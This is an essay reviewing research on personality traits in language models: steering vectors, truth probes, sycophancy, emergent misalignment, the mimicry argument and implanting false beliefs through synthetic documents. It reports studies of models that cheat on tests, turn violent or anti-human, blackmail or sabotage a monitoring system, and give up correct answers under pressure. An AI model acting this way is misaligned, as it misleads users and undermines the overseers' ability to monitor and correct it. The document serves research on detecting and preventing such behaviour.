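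On this evidence, the model uses the "calm" vector for every character, so the vector itself is not a trait of Claude. When and how strongly the model uses it while playing the Assistant could still be a trait. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors in the base and post-trained models, just before each began its reply. Post-training increased the activity of "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were very similar on neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted the Assistant's emotional tone generally. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models.

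Sofroniew and colleagues reject the idea that these are merely representations of characters. The model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever drives the Assistant's behaviour also drives that work. This is a good answer for a tester who wants to predict how the Assistant will behave, but it gives no reason to expect the same behaviour when a prompt assigns the model another character.

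Beliefs allow a clearer comparison between a role and the model that plays it, because a character can assert things the model has learned are false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 characters: ten historical people, such as Darwin, and five typical figures of an era. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

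The researchers induced the roles through prompts, examples in the conversation and two kinds of further training. The first trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, teaches a model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it harmful in many other ways.

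They also tested behaviour by having the model assert one of the false claims, replying that many experts disagree, and recording whether it stood by the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
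| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, and its probe score covers only those that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The first two rows can be compared more directly. The model trained on in-character answers identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time when asked about itself, so it had taken on the role. Yet it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. Prompting also changed what the model said without changing the probe's reading much. With these lighter methods, the model seems to retain its own representation of the facts while playing the role.

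Open Character Training blurred that separation. At a deeper layer, where the probe was more reliable, claims that the character believed moved 0.20 further towards "true" than the matched claims, and this difference was positive for all 15 characters. The model also denied modern facts more often than before. So how separate a role is from the model's own view of the world may depend on the training.

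### Labelling what a model believes

To train a probe for belief, researchers need examples of statements that the model believes and statements that it doesn't, but nobody has an independent list of these. Sturgeon and colleagues labelled statements by whether they are true, which works if the model accepts ordinary facts. This assumption is least safe for disputed claims, where the probe may respond to something else that usually goes with truth.

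Their own results suggest that it does. After training on in-character answers, false claims that the character would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that people of the era accepted. Training had raised the false claims' score by only 0.05, so they must have scored nearly 0.4 beforehand, whereas ordinary false statements average 0. Once-respected theories probably sound more plausible than random errors. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief.

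Training can also change the truth direction. After emergent misalignment, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58, so the researchers trained a new probe for each misaligned model, using the same true and false labels. This assumes that the model still treats ordinary facts as true, and the probe could give misleading results if training had changed that too.

If researchers instead labeled whatever the model asserts as its beliefs, a probe trained on those labels would learn to predict assertions. It would count the existence of the aether as a belief of any model that asserted it while convincingly playing Darwin. The probe therefore could not be used to check the model's statements.

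Sturgeon and colleagues define belief as a combination of probe scores, willingness to defend a claim and reasoning from it, which they present as a convenient shorthand in Dennett's spirit. These measures are only loosely correlated. For the characters, the model defended about 27 per cent of the claims whose probe score was one standard deviation above average and 7 per cent of those one standard deviation below, and the average correlation was 0.21. When the measures conflict, the definition doesn't settle whether the model believes the claim. A later section covers similar tests on facts implanted by training.

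Trait directions have the same difficulty. Researchers named the "desperate" vector after a word in the instructions for writing stories, and steering supported the name because it made the model behave somewhat like a desperate person. The experiments show that the vector contributes to blackmail and cheating in the situations tested. Researchers would have to test directly whether it also makes a model abandon a long task or give worse advice.

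## Whether a trait needs a single internal representation

Sofroniew and colleagues found several vectors that made Claude more sycophantic, so no single vector controls sycophancy in that model. The word also covers different behaviours. One model may drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects, while another praises a weak poem, and different mechanisms might produce these behaviours.

### One cause or several

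On one view, a trait without a common internal cause is only a label for similar outputs. Suppose a tester sees a model give in to users on historical facts and predicts that it will also flatter bad poets. The prediction has a basis if one mechanism produces both behaviours, but if two unrelated mechanisms do, the tester has only given them the same name. Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for regularities in language that researchers mistake for psychological traits. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument about concepts, that a model connects different descriptions of a thing through one internal representation. A single representation of caution might likewise let a model treat a contract, a wild mushroom and an unprotected file as cases of the same problem.

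On the other view, a trait may be a stable pattern that several mechanisms produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus and a person could both be in pain despite their different nervous systems, because what makes a state pain is the role it plays. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. By the same reasoning, two models could be sycophantic through different mechanisms, and one model could be sycophantic through different mechanisms in two situations.

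Some psychologists don't assume a common cause. In their network models, habits and feelings cause one another. Someone who likes people goes to parties, makes friends there and so goes to more parties, and these things correlate without an extraversion trait causing them. (Such a network links parts of a person, whereas Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network links predictions.) Denny Borsboom, who had defended the condition that an attribute must cause the scores, later helped develop this approach. Genuine structure, as defined at the start, has to be stable and support predictions, and several linked mechanisms could meet both conditions.

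### Double dissociation and the transfer test

Double dissociation is a standard way for neuropsychologists to find out whether two abilities depend on different processes. Some patients with brain damage can repeat a telephone number but can't remember what they did that morning. This alone doesn't prove that the abilities are separate, because remembering the morning may be harder, and damage may affect the harder task first. But other patients remember the morning well and struggle to repeat the number, and difficulty can't explain both patterns.

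For language models, the equivalent is to change one behaviour while leaving the other intact, then do the reverse. Researchers also use a transfer test, in which they build a probe or steering vector from examples of one behaviour and apply it to the other. If it works about as well there, the model probably represents the two in a similar way.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, applied this to two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual kind, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, the user objects and the assistant gives in. In the opinion kind, the assistant gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. The researchers generated 3,000 conversations of each kind and had two models write the last reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88 per cent of the labels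 in a sample. The final set for each kind contained 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies.

The table gives probe results as AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one (guessing gives 0.5). For steering, it gives the largest change in the rate of sycophantic replies. "Same" means the researchers built the probe or vector from the kind of sycophancy they tested it on, and "other" means they built it from the other kind.

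| Test | Gemma 3 12B, same | Gemma 3 12B, other | Llama 3.1 8B, same | Llama 3.1 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting factual sycophancy (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Detecting opinion sycophancy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Steering factual sycophancy | 68 points | 64 points | 22 points | 11 points |
| Steering opinion sycophancy | 80 points | 82 points | 59 points | 19 points |

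In Gemma, factual and opinion sycophancy look like a single trait. Their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy as much as the opinion vector did. In Llama, the vectors were nearly unrelated (−0.11) and the probes transferred poorly, but this isn't a clean double dissociation because each vector still had a third to a half of the other's effect. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong general conclusion.

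The probes may have detected wording as well as sycophancy. A classifier given only the word frequencies of the replies scored 0.97 and 0.91 on Gemma's two sets, almost matching the probes, and 0.88 and 0.84 on Llama's. Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of each reply, after the model had written something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" Gemma's two kinds of sycophancy could therefore look alike partly because Gemma apologizes the same way in both.

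Reading the activations before the reply avoids this problem. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, did this with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using trivia questions the models had first answered correctly. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, a direction seemed to predict whether Qwen would give in, with an AUC of 0.81. When the researchers scored each question with a direction built only from the other questions, the AUC fell to 0.53. On the full data, the best values were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly detected whether a user had objected, so it could find a strong signal when there was one.

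These models are far smaller than those Baez and colleagues used, and the researchers looked only for a single direction at one position in the text. They acknowledge that attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) or a combination of several directions might still carry the tendency. But their pilot gives reason to be wary of any direction that researchers test on the same examples they built it from.

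### Agreement, praise and simpler traits

Flattery differs from agreement more than facts differ from opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours on sums and simple facts that the models knew. Sycophantic agreement means accepting a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement means accepting a correct one. Sycophantic praise means adding something like "You are brilliant", whether or not the claim is right.

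In early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07), though they became somewhat more similar again in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. Averaged across layers, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other two by at most 1.0. Praise was less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding its direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

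Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one vector because a vector built from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture. If two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the one halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so adding it strengthens both. The same arithmetic explains why a probe that Baez and colleagues trained on both kinds of sycophancy reached 0.92 on each in Llama. A single vector that works on several behaviours is therefore poor evidence that they have one cause.

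Steering one behaviour without changing another doesn't rule out a common cause. A cough medicine that leaves a fever unchanged doesn't show that the cough and the fever have different causes, since both may come from one infection. Similarly, a general tendency to please could lead a model both to agree and to praise, and altering only the later step that produces praise would leave agreement unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues rightly argue that changing a shared mechanism should affect every behaviour that depends on it, but they may have changed a later step instead. The two kinds of agreement they compare also differ in whether the claim is true, so the separation between them may come partly from the model's representation of truth. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to dishonesty.

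Sycophancy may also be a mixture of traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) proposed building it from the narrow traits of the HEXACO inventory. One of their five combinations adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, which should produce a model that agrees with emotional statements without probing them. They planned to test the combinations by steering, but at that stage reported only cosine similarities in models of up to 3 billion parameters. All five combinations include an aspect of agreeableness, yet the sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion.

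The same researchers tested a related idea in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026). They gave Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure, with prompts for three motives: warmth, wanting approval and avoiding conflict. A language model that saw only the replies identified which of five conditions they came from 58 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The activations separated the motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the activations also reflect the prompts, which differed between conditions. Probes still reached 97 per cent without those prompts, but the situations then differed, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have picked up regularities in the text.

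Inside the model, the three forms shared one dominant direction, differed in weaker ones, and used largely the same attention heads. Adding the eight main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the change in behaviour, but removing them from an approval-seeking run had less than 7 per cent of the effect of blanking out the whole layer. The model evidently had other ways to produce the behaviour, so a successful steering experiment does not establish that a trait has a single representation.

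### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from training. When Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it expressed anti-human views and gave violent recommendations in answer to unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code didn't. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about what in a language model could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that a few thousand pieces of code can't teach a model what a villain would say about politics or dinner guests. They say the model must have learned this earlier, and the new training makes it available by shifting activations along a direction for an evil persona. Some simple kinds of further training can have exactly the same effect as steering. In one experiment they describe, models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on extreme sports ended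 up with highly correlated directions for misalignment.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this account. The study compared four open models before and after harmful training. The training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, among others, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made an aligned model misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases, or brought a misaligned model almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

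Other results are evidence against a single fixed cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an attempt to block an unwanted trait by penalizing its direction during training. Training then produced the same trait along other directions, an example of multiple realizability within one model. Removing a whole set of persona directions worked better, and the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the training data.

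Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can cause misalignment. A few good examples had seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but the paper finds that this depended largely on response length. With lengths equalized, the models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart instead of moving the Assistant towards a harmful one. To distinguish the two explanations, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how its personas answer questionnaires, then checking whether the Assistant still turns harmful.

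Even if the persona account is right, a character rather than a single trait connects the behaviours. Insecure code, contempt for people and dangerous advice don't belong to any one ordinary trait, but they all suit a villain. This supports the idea that very different outputs can have a common cause, but it doesn't show that there is such a cause for each trait word.

### Traits as positions among personas

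Beckmann and Butlin suggest that directions for personas form a space with few dimensions. A position in this space would determine a whole profile of dispositions, and the model would tend to settle in a few stable regions, such as those of the Assistant and the evil persona. Caution could then depend on a persona's position along several directions, without needing a direction of its own, and traits would change together when that position changed.

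In a 2026 study, Lu and others had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then looked for the few directions along which the roles differed most. Four directions covered 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction was similar in all three models and ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. The next ones differed between models. Nineteen is not very few, and another choice of roles might have given a different number.

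The main direction, which Lu's group calls the Assistant Axis, affects behaviour. In one conversation, a user gradually led Qwen 3 32B into claiming to be conscious, and the model's activations drifted away from the Assistant end. When the researchers limited the drift, the claims stopped. In a small follow-up on this conversation, Beckmann and Butlin altered the activations stored from the model's earlier replies. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a language model every time with it. The persona thus persists partly through the stored activations, so it may last as long as the conversation without being a property of the model.

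In a second follow-up, the researchers limited the drift only while the model was writing. This barely changed where its activations lay on the axis while it read the user's messages. They infer that, while reading, the model uses the axis to represent the user. If so, a reading on the axis describes whoever is speaking, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions.

### The structure of human impressions

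This matters for a September 2026 study by Geng, Abend and colleagues, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which examined whether traits relate to one another inside a model as they do in people's impressions of others. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". The researchers correlated every pair of scales across the characters.

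The researchers found a direction in Qwen2.5 7B for each of 385 scales by contrasting the model's portrayals of characters from the two ends of the scale (such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning"). They then correlated every pair of directions and compared the 73,920 results with the human ones. The two sets correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 without near-synonyms. The model's two main dimensions were competence and warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of others.

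This is strong evidence about the model's concepts but weak evidence about its traits. A novelist may know how cruelty, charm and cowardice go together without being cruel. The researchers built every direction from the model's portrayals of other characters, and they didn't measure where its default Assistant falls on any scale. They studied only one model and, as they note, did not test whether it uses this structure. They interpret the match as a sign that the structure is latent in language. Some of the match may also come from the model's knowledge of the characters that the volunteers rated, since on a common set of 220 scales the correlation was 0.64 without character names and 0.78 with them.

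When the researchers applied the directions to lines spoken by 256 characters they had not used before, the profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings. In a typical failure, Aladdin, whom people see as a spontaneous joker, was scored as studious because of his clever talk. The directions therefore seem to capture how someone sounds, and a model's own words could mislead in the same way.

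Still, a model's concepts could affect which traits change together. If training makes the Assistant colder by moving it along the model's direction for warmth, the Assistant might also become less forgiving, because the directions for warmth and forgiveness are close. Emergent misalignment may be an extreme case, in which the model's concept of a villain links insecure code to a wish for domination. Researchers could test this by training a model on one trait and checking whether its other traits change in proportion to how close they are to the trained trait in the model's activations.

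### What a common cause adds

A common cause helps most with control. In Gemma, suppressing the factual direction would also reduce opinion sycophancy. In Llama, one combined vector cut factual sycophancy to 11 per cent and opinion sycophancy to 14 per cent before the replies deteriorated too much, while two separately adjusted vectors cut them to 9 and 7 per cent. Two vectors were likely to do somewhat better anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow more combinations than one, but halving opinion sycophancy is a useful gain.

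A unified representation helps predict behaviour less than the argument for unity assumes. Before any steering, Gemma gave in on 74 per cent of the factual conversations and 26 per cent of the opinion ones, not counting unclear replies. Llama gave in on 34 per cent of the factual conversations and 44 per cent of the opinion ones. Gemma had the more unified representation but behaved less uniformly, so its rate on factual conversations would have been a poor predictor of its rate on opinion ones. A tester can infer from a shared direction that two behaviours will probably change together when someone intervenes, but not how often each occurs, since different situations may activate the direction to different degrees.

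Conversely, behaviour can be predictable even when nobody has found a direction for it. The two small models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested abandoned correct answers for wrong ones in 42 and 43 per cent of cases. Qwen did so most often when the user merely asked "Are you sure?" (50 per cent, against 38 per cent for an emotional appeal). Llama did so more often after an emotional appeal (52 per cent) than after "Are you sure?" (38 per cent). A tester can use these differences, which resemble the patterns across situations that Mischel and Shoda counted as part of personality.

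The lack of a single representation therefore refutes the claim that one inner cause produces all the behaviour, but the model may still have the trait. Ruling out a single cause also requires a thorough search, because the cause may lie further upstream or take a form that simple directions can't capture. If a trait is whatever causes the scores, as Borsboom and his colleagues held in 2004, then Llama has two traits where Gemma has one. A dispositionalist can still attribute a single trait to each model, provided that the behaviours are related in a way that supports predictions.

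If the behaviours grouped under a trait word don't occur together, the word may be too broad. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports a survey by Meryl Ye and others in which 94 per cent of experts considered AI sycophancy a problem, but agreement on whether particular cases were sycophantic was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. There is little reason to expect one mechanism behind a category whose members experts can't agree on. A tester can avoid this problem by naming the behaviour more exactly, for instance as "gives up correct answers when users object", and testing separately whether the model also flatters.

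## Whether traits learned from descriptive text are imitation

Even when a tester has named a behaviour exactly, one can object that anything a language model does is weaker evidence of a trait than the same behaviour in a person. Developers train models to reproduce text that people wrote, and people with a given trait write in characteristic ways. A model that has learned to write in those ways will show signs of the trait whether or not it has the trait.

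### The mimicry argument and the gaming problem

Philosophers have developed this objection most fully for consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, start from mimicry in animals. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern because birds avoid it, so the pattern indicates toxicity in monarchs but is little evidence of whether a viceroy is toxic.

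When a person says "hello", the word indicates an intention to greet, but a toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children would hear it. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that language models are more complicated cases of this. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of California, it may answer "Sacramento", and in a person that answer would indicate knowledge. But pretraining rewards only a match with human text, so the model's answer would change if people had written something else, but not if the capital were different and the texts were the same.

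Their argument has three steps:

1. When something shows a sign because it mimics something else, the sign is not normally enough to infer the feature that it indicates in the original.
2. Many AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness.
3. We therefore can't infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would justify the inference in a human.

The argument removes a reason to believe the feature is present, but it is not a reason to believe the feature is absent. A viceroy might be toxic to some predators, and a model might have acquired human-like internal states because they helped it match human text. Attributing the feature still requires direct evidence of it, or an argument that the sign could not occur without it.

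In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch says that language models "game our criteria" for sentience, the capacity to feel, because their training data probably contains everything they need to be persuasive. Someone who studies mice doesn't have to worry that a mouse knows what people find persuasive and is acting on that knowledge. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* compares this gaming to greenwashing, in which a company knows what consumers take as evidence of environmental care and fakes it. The article proposes looking for markers deep in the computation that a system can't fake.

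In that comparison the system has a goal of persuading people, but the mimicry argument does not require a goal. Post-training rewards replies that people approve of, and people approve of careful, agreeable assistants. This could produce the flattering questionnaire profiles described in earlier sections even if no model ever tried to impress anyone.

### What changes when the feature is a trait

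Consciousness is hard to test for partly because many people think a being could behave exactly as they do and still lack it. Caution, by contrast, consists largely in what an agent does. The mimicry argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a model that talks cautiously will act cautiously, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a model that acts cautiously in many different situations has a cautious disposition.

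Schwitzgebel and Pober come close to this point when they discuss how demanding different kinds of mimicry are. A toy needs to say only one word to delight children, but the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. By the same reasoning, a model that had to convince a tester it was cautious, on any task the tester chose, would need some way of recognizing which mistakes are serious, and it would then have much of what "caution" means.

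Learning from descriptions can produce more than imitation. A trainee nurse who reads reports of fatal overdoses may start to check every dose twice, and learning this from text does not make her caution an imitation. Schwitzgebel and Pober can accept this. They contrast mimicry with the way children learn words. A child who repeats "blicket" after hearing an adult name an object does so because she has understood what the word refers to. A child who picks up a pretend briefcase and announces that she is late for work is mimicking. Both children learned from adults, but they differ in what now produces their behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that an entity's history affects what observers may conclude about it, but they take no position on whether it also affects which mental features the entity has. They add that rewards for correct answers and successful actions make models less purely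 mimics, and that their argument would not apply to models trained mainly by acting in the world.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) gives a broader reply. According to this reply, if an AI system passes every test that a person would pass, including long and responsive conversation, the evidence is the same for both, so anyone who still treats the AI differently must be relying on a metaphysical commitment. Someone who suspends judgment about the machine should also suspend judgment about other people.

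Two butterflies can look identical and still differ. A bird that knew which one was a viceroy would have good reason to treat them differently, based on ordinary evidence about how each got its wings. The argument that a perfect imitation is the real thing works better for traits, because a system that was careful in every possible situation would be cautious. But no existing model imitates anything perfectly, so the useful question is where the resemblance breaks down.

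### Roles and personas

If a model's behaviour is role play, its traits might belong only to the role. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) examines the idea that AI agents are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour, engaged in role play. Shanahan draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who directed attention to how people use words. In one scenario, people spend a long time with agents in a virtual world and come to speak of them as fellow conscious beings. On Shanahan's approach, nothing more needs to be said about whether the agents are conscious. He also considers that researchers might find mechanisms behind the mimicry that do the same job as those in human brains, or that people might develop a new vocabulary for such agents. The trait names that researchers have derived from models' own behaviour are a modest step towards that vocabulary.

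The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues treats the Assistant as a character refined in post-training. They describe a range of views about what is behind the character. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. At the other, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas, for example by switching to whichever one keeps the user engaged. If the operating-system view is right, a tester who understands the Assistant's caution can predict the system's behaviour, but on the shoggoth view the caution might end when it stopped being useful to the network.

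Some of the observations by Marks and colleagues look like mimicry. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a goal. Taking the model's statement literally would mean attributing to it a goal from other people's writing.

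In another experiment, a user tosses a coin to decide the Assistant's task. Heads means a probability problem, tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply, and the text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 such texts, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent. Because the unfinished sentence was the user's, this suggests that the Assistant's preferences aren't confined to its own lines. It doesn't show whether they belong to the network or have spread from one character into the rest of the text.

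Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other researchers have since tested how far descriptions can shape a model's behaviour in this way.

### Teaching a model false facts

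Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied facts instead of traits, but their method suits both. They gave a model false claims and tested whether it treated them like things it already knew. They call the extent to which it does so belief depth, and compared three ways of producing it:

- Prompting. Claude wrote 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
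- Direct editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed the parameters associated with particular statements, such as the right temperature for baking a cake.
- Synthetic document finetuning. The model trained further on 40,000 machine-written documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that all presupposed the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The experiments tested 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four classes of plausibility, and each claim came with a description of a world in which it was true.

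| Class | Example | How document training fared |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Passed, including on the strictest internal test |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Passed on behaviour; three of five claims passed the strictest internal test |
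| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly passed on behaviour; failed the strictest internal test |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mixed on behaviour; failed the internal tests |

The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the claim without asking about it directly. For the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the model had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Models given the claim through prompting or document training passed most of these tests, while directly edited models did not.

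To test how firmly the models held the claim, the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model.

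Making a reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, think for longer also did little to change its belief in the implanted claims. This is weaker evidence of depth, because the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false, so it would tend to keep shallow beliefs as well as deep ones. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little reason to criticize their own firmly held beliefs.

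The internal tests used two kinds of probe, the first of which was a truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. After prompting or document training, it classified most of the false claims as true and the correct versions as false. By this test, a persuasive prompt seemed to change what the model represented as true. By contrast, prompts that assign a historical role barely changed the results of the truth probes described earlier, possibly because a role prompt specifies who is speaking, while a persuasive prompt describes the world.

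The second probe was trained to detect any difference between the implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts the model already knew. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The true implanted claims were a control, because a probe that merely recognized machine-written training material would have flagged them too. The probe caught most of the false claims. Among those implanted by training on documents, though, it missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

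Even a successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim. When the researchers examined what the second probe relied on, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

### Why egregious claims fail

The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Ordinary questioning would have suggested that the model believed the claim, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the statement as false.

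The claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance conflicts with almost anything a model knows about astronomy. Under the real law, the square of a planet's year grows with the cube of its distance from the Sun. Under the false one, the year would grow with the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last 5.2², or about 27, Earth years instead of 12. The 40,000 documents could explain away some of these conflicts but hardly all of them. A claim about which tour a golfer joined would conflict with very little else the model knows.

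The comparison suggests that descriptive training should instill a trait best when the model has few earlier associations with it, and worst when the trait contradicts much of what the model has learned about the kind of character it plays. Slocum and colleagues tested only separate factual claims and leave open whether the results extend to values.

The tests compare implanted claims with the model's "genuine knowledge", which the model also learned from text. If an implanted claim behaves like the model's knowledge that Sacramento is the capital of California, Schwitzgebel and Pober can reply that the model only mimics that knowledge as well. The experiments can therefore show whether a new belief is as deep as the model's other beliefs, but not whether those are beliefs in the human sense. They do show that claims from the same source, taught by the same procedure, end up at very different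 depths, so a tester can't predict how a model will behave just from knowing that it learned something from descriptions.

### When later training exposes an attitude

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where an attitude passed the behavioural tests and still had an unexpected effect. They studied reward hacking, such as cheating on programming tests. Models that learn to cheat this way can become malicious in other ways, a form of emergent misalignment. Developers can often prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

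Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could replace the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. They then applied most of the behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not*. The model spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, reasoned from that attitude on related tasks, kept it under hostile questioning and in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

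Next they trained it on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time, with or without the documents. The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour, and two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

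| Training before the cheating | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs |
| None, but an inoculation prompt during the cheating | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents approving of reward hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs |

All four runs with the documents scored higher than all five without them. Only one of the 126 ways of dividing nine scores into groups of four and five gives that result, so the p-value is 0.008. Part of the gap existed before the cheating began, because the documents alone made the model more willing to sabotage the monitoring system. The difference was still significant without the sabotage scenario (p = 0.016).

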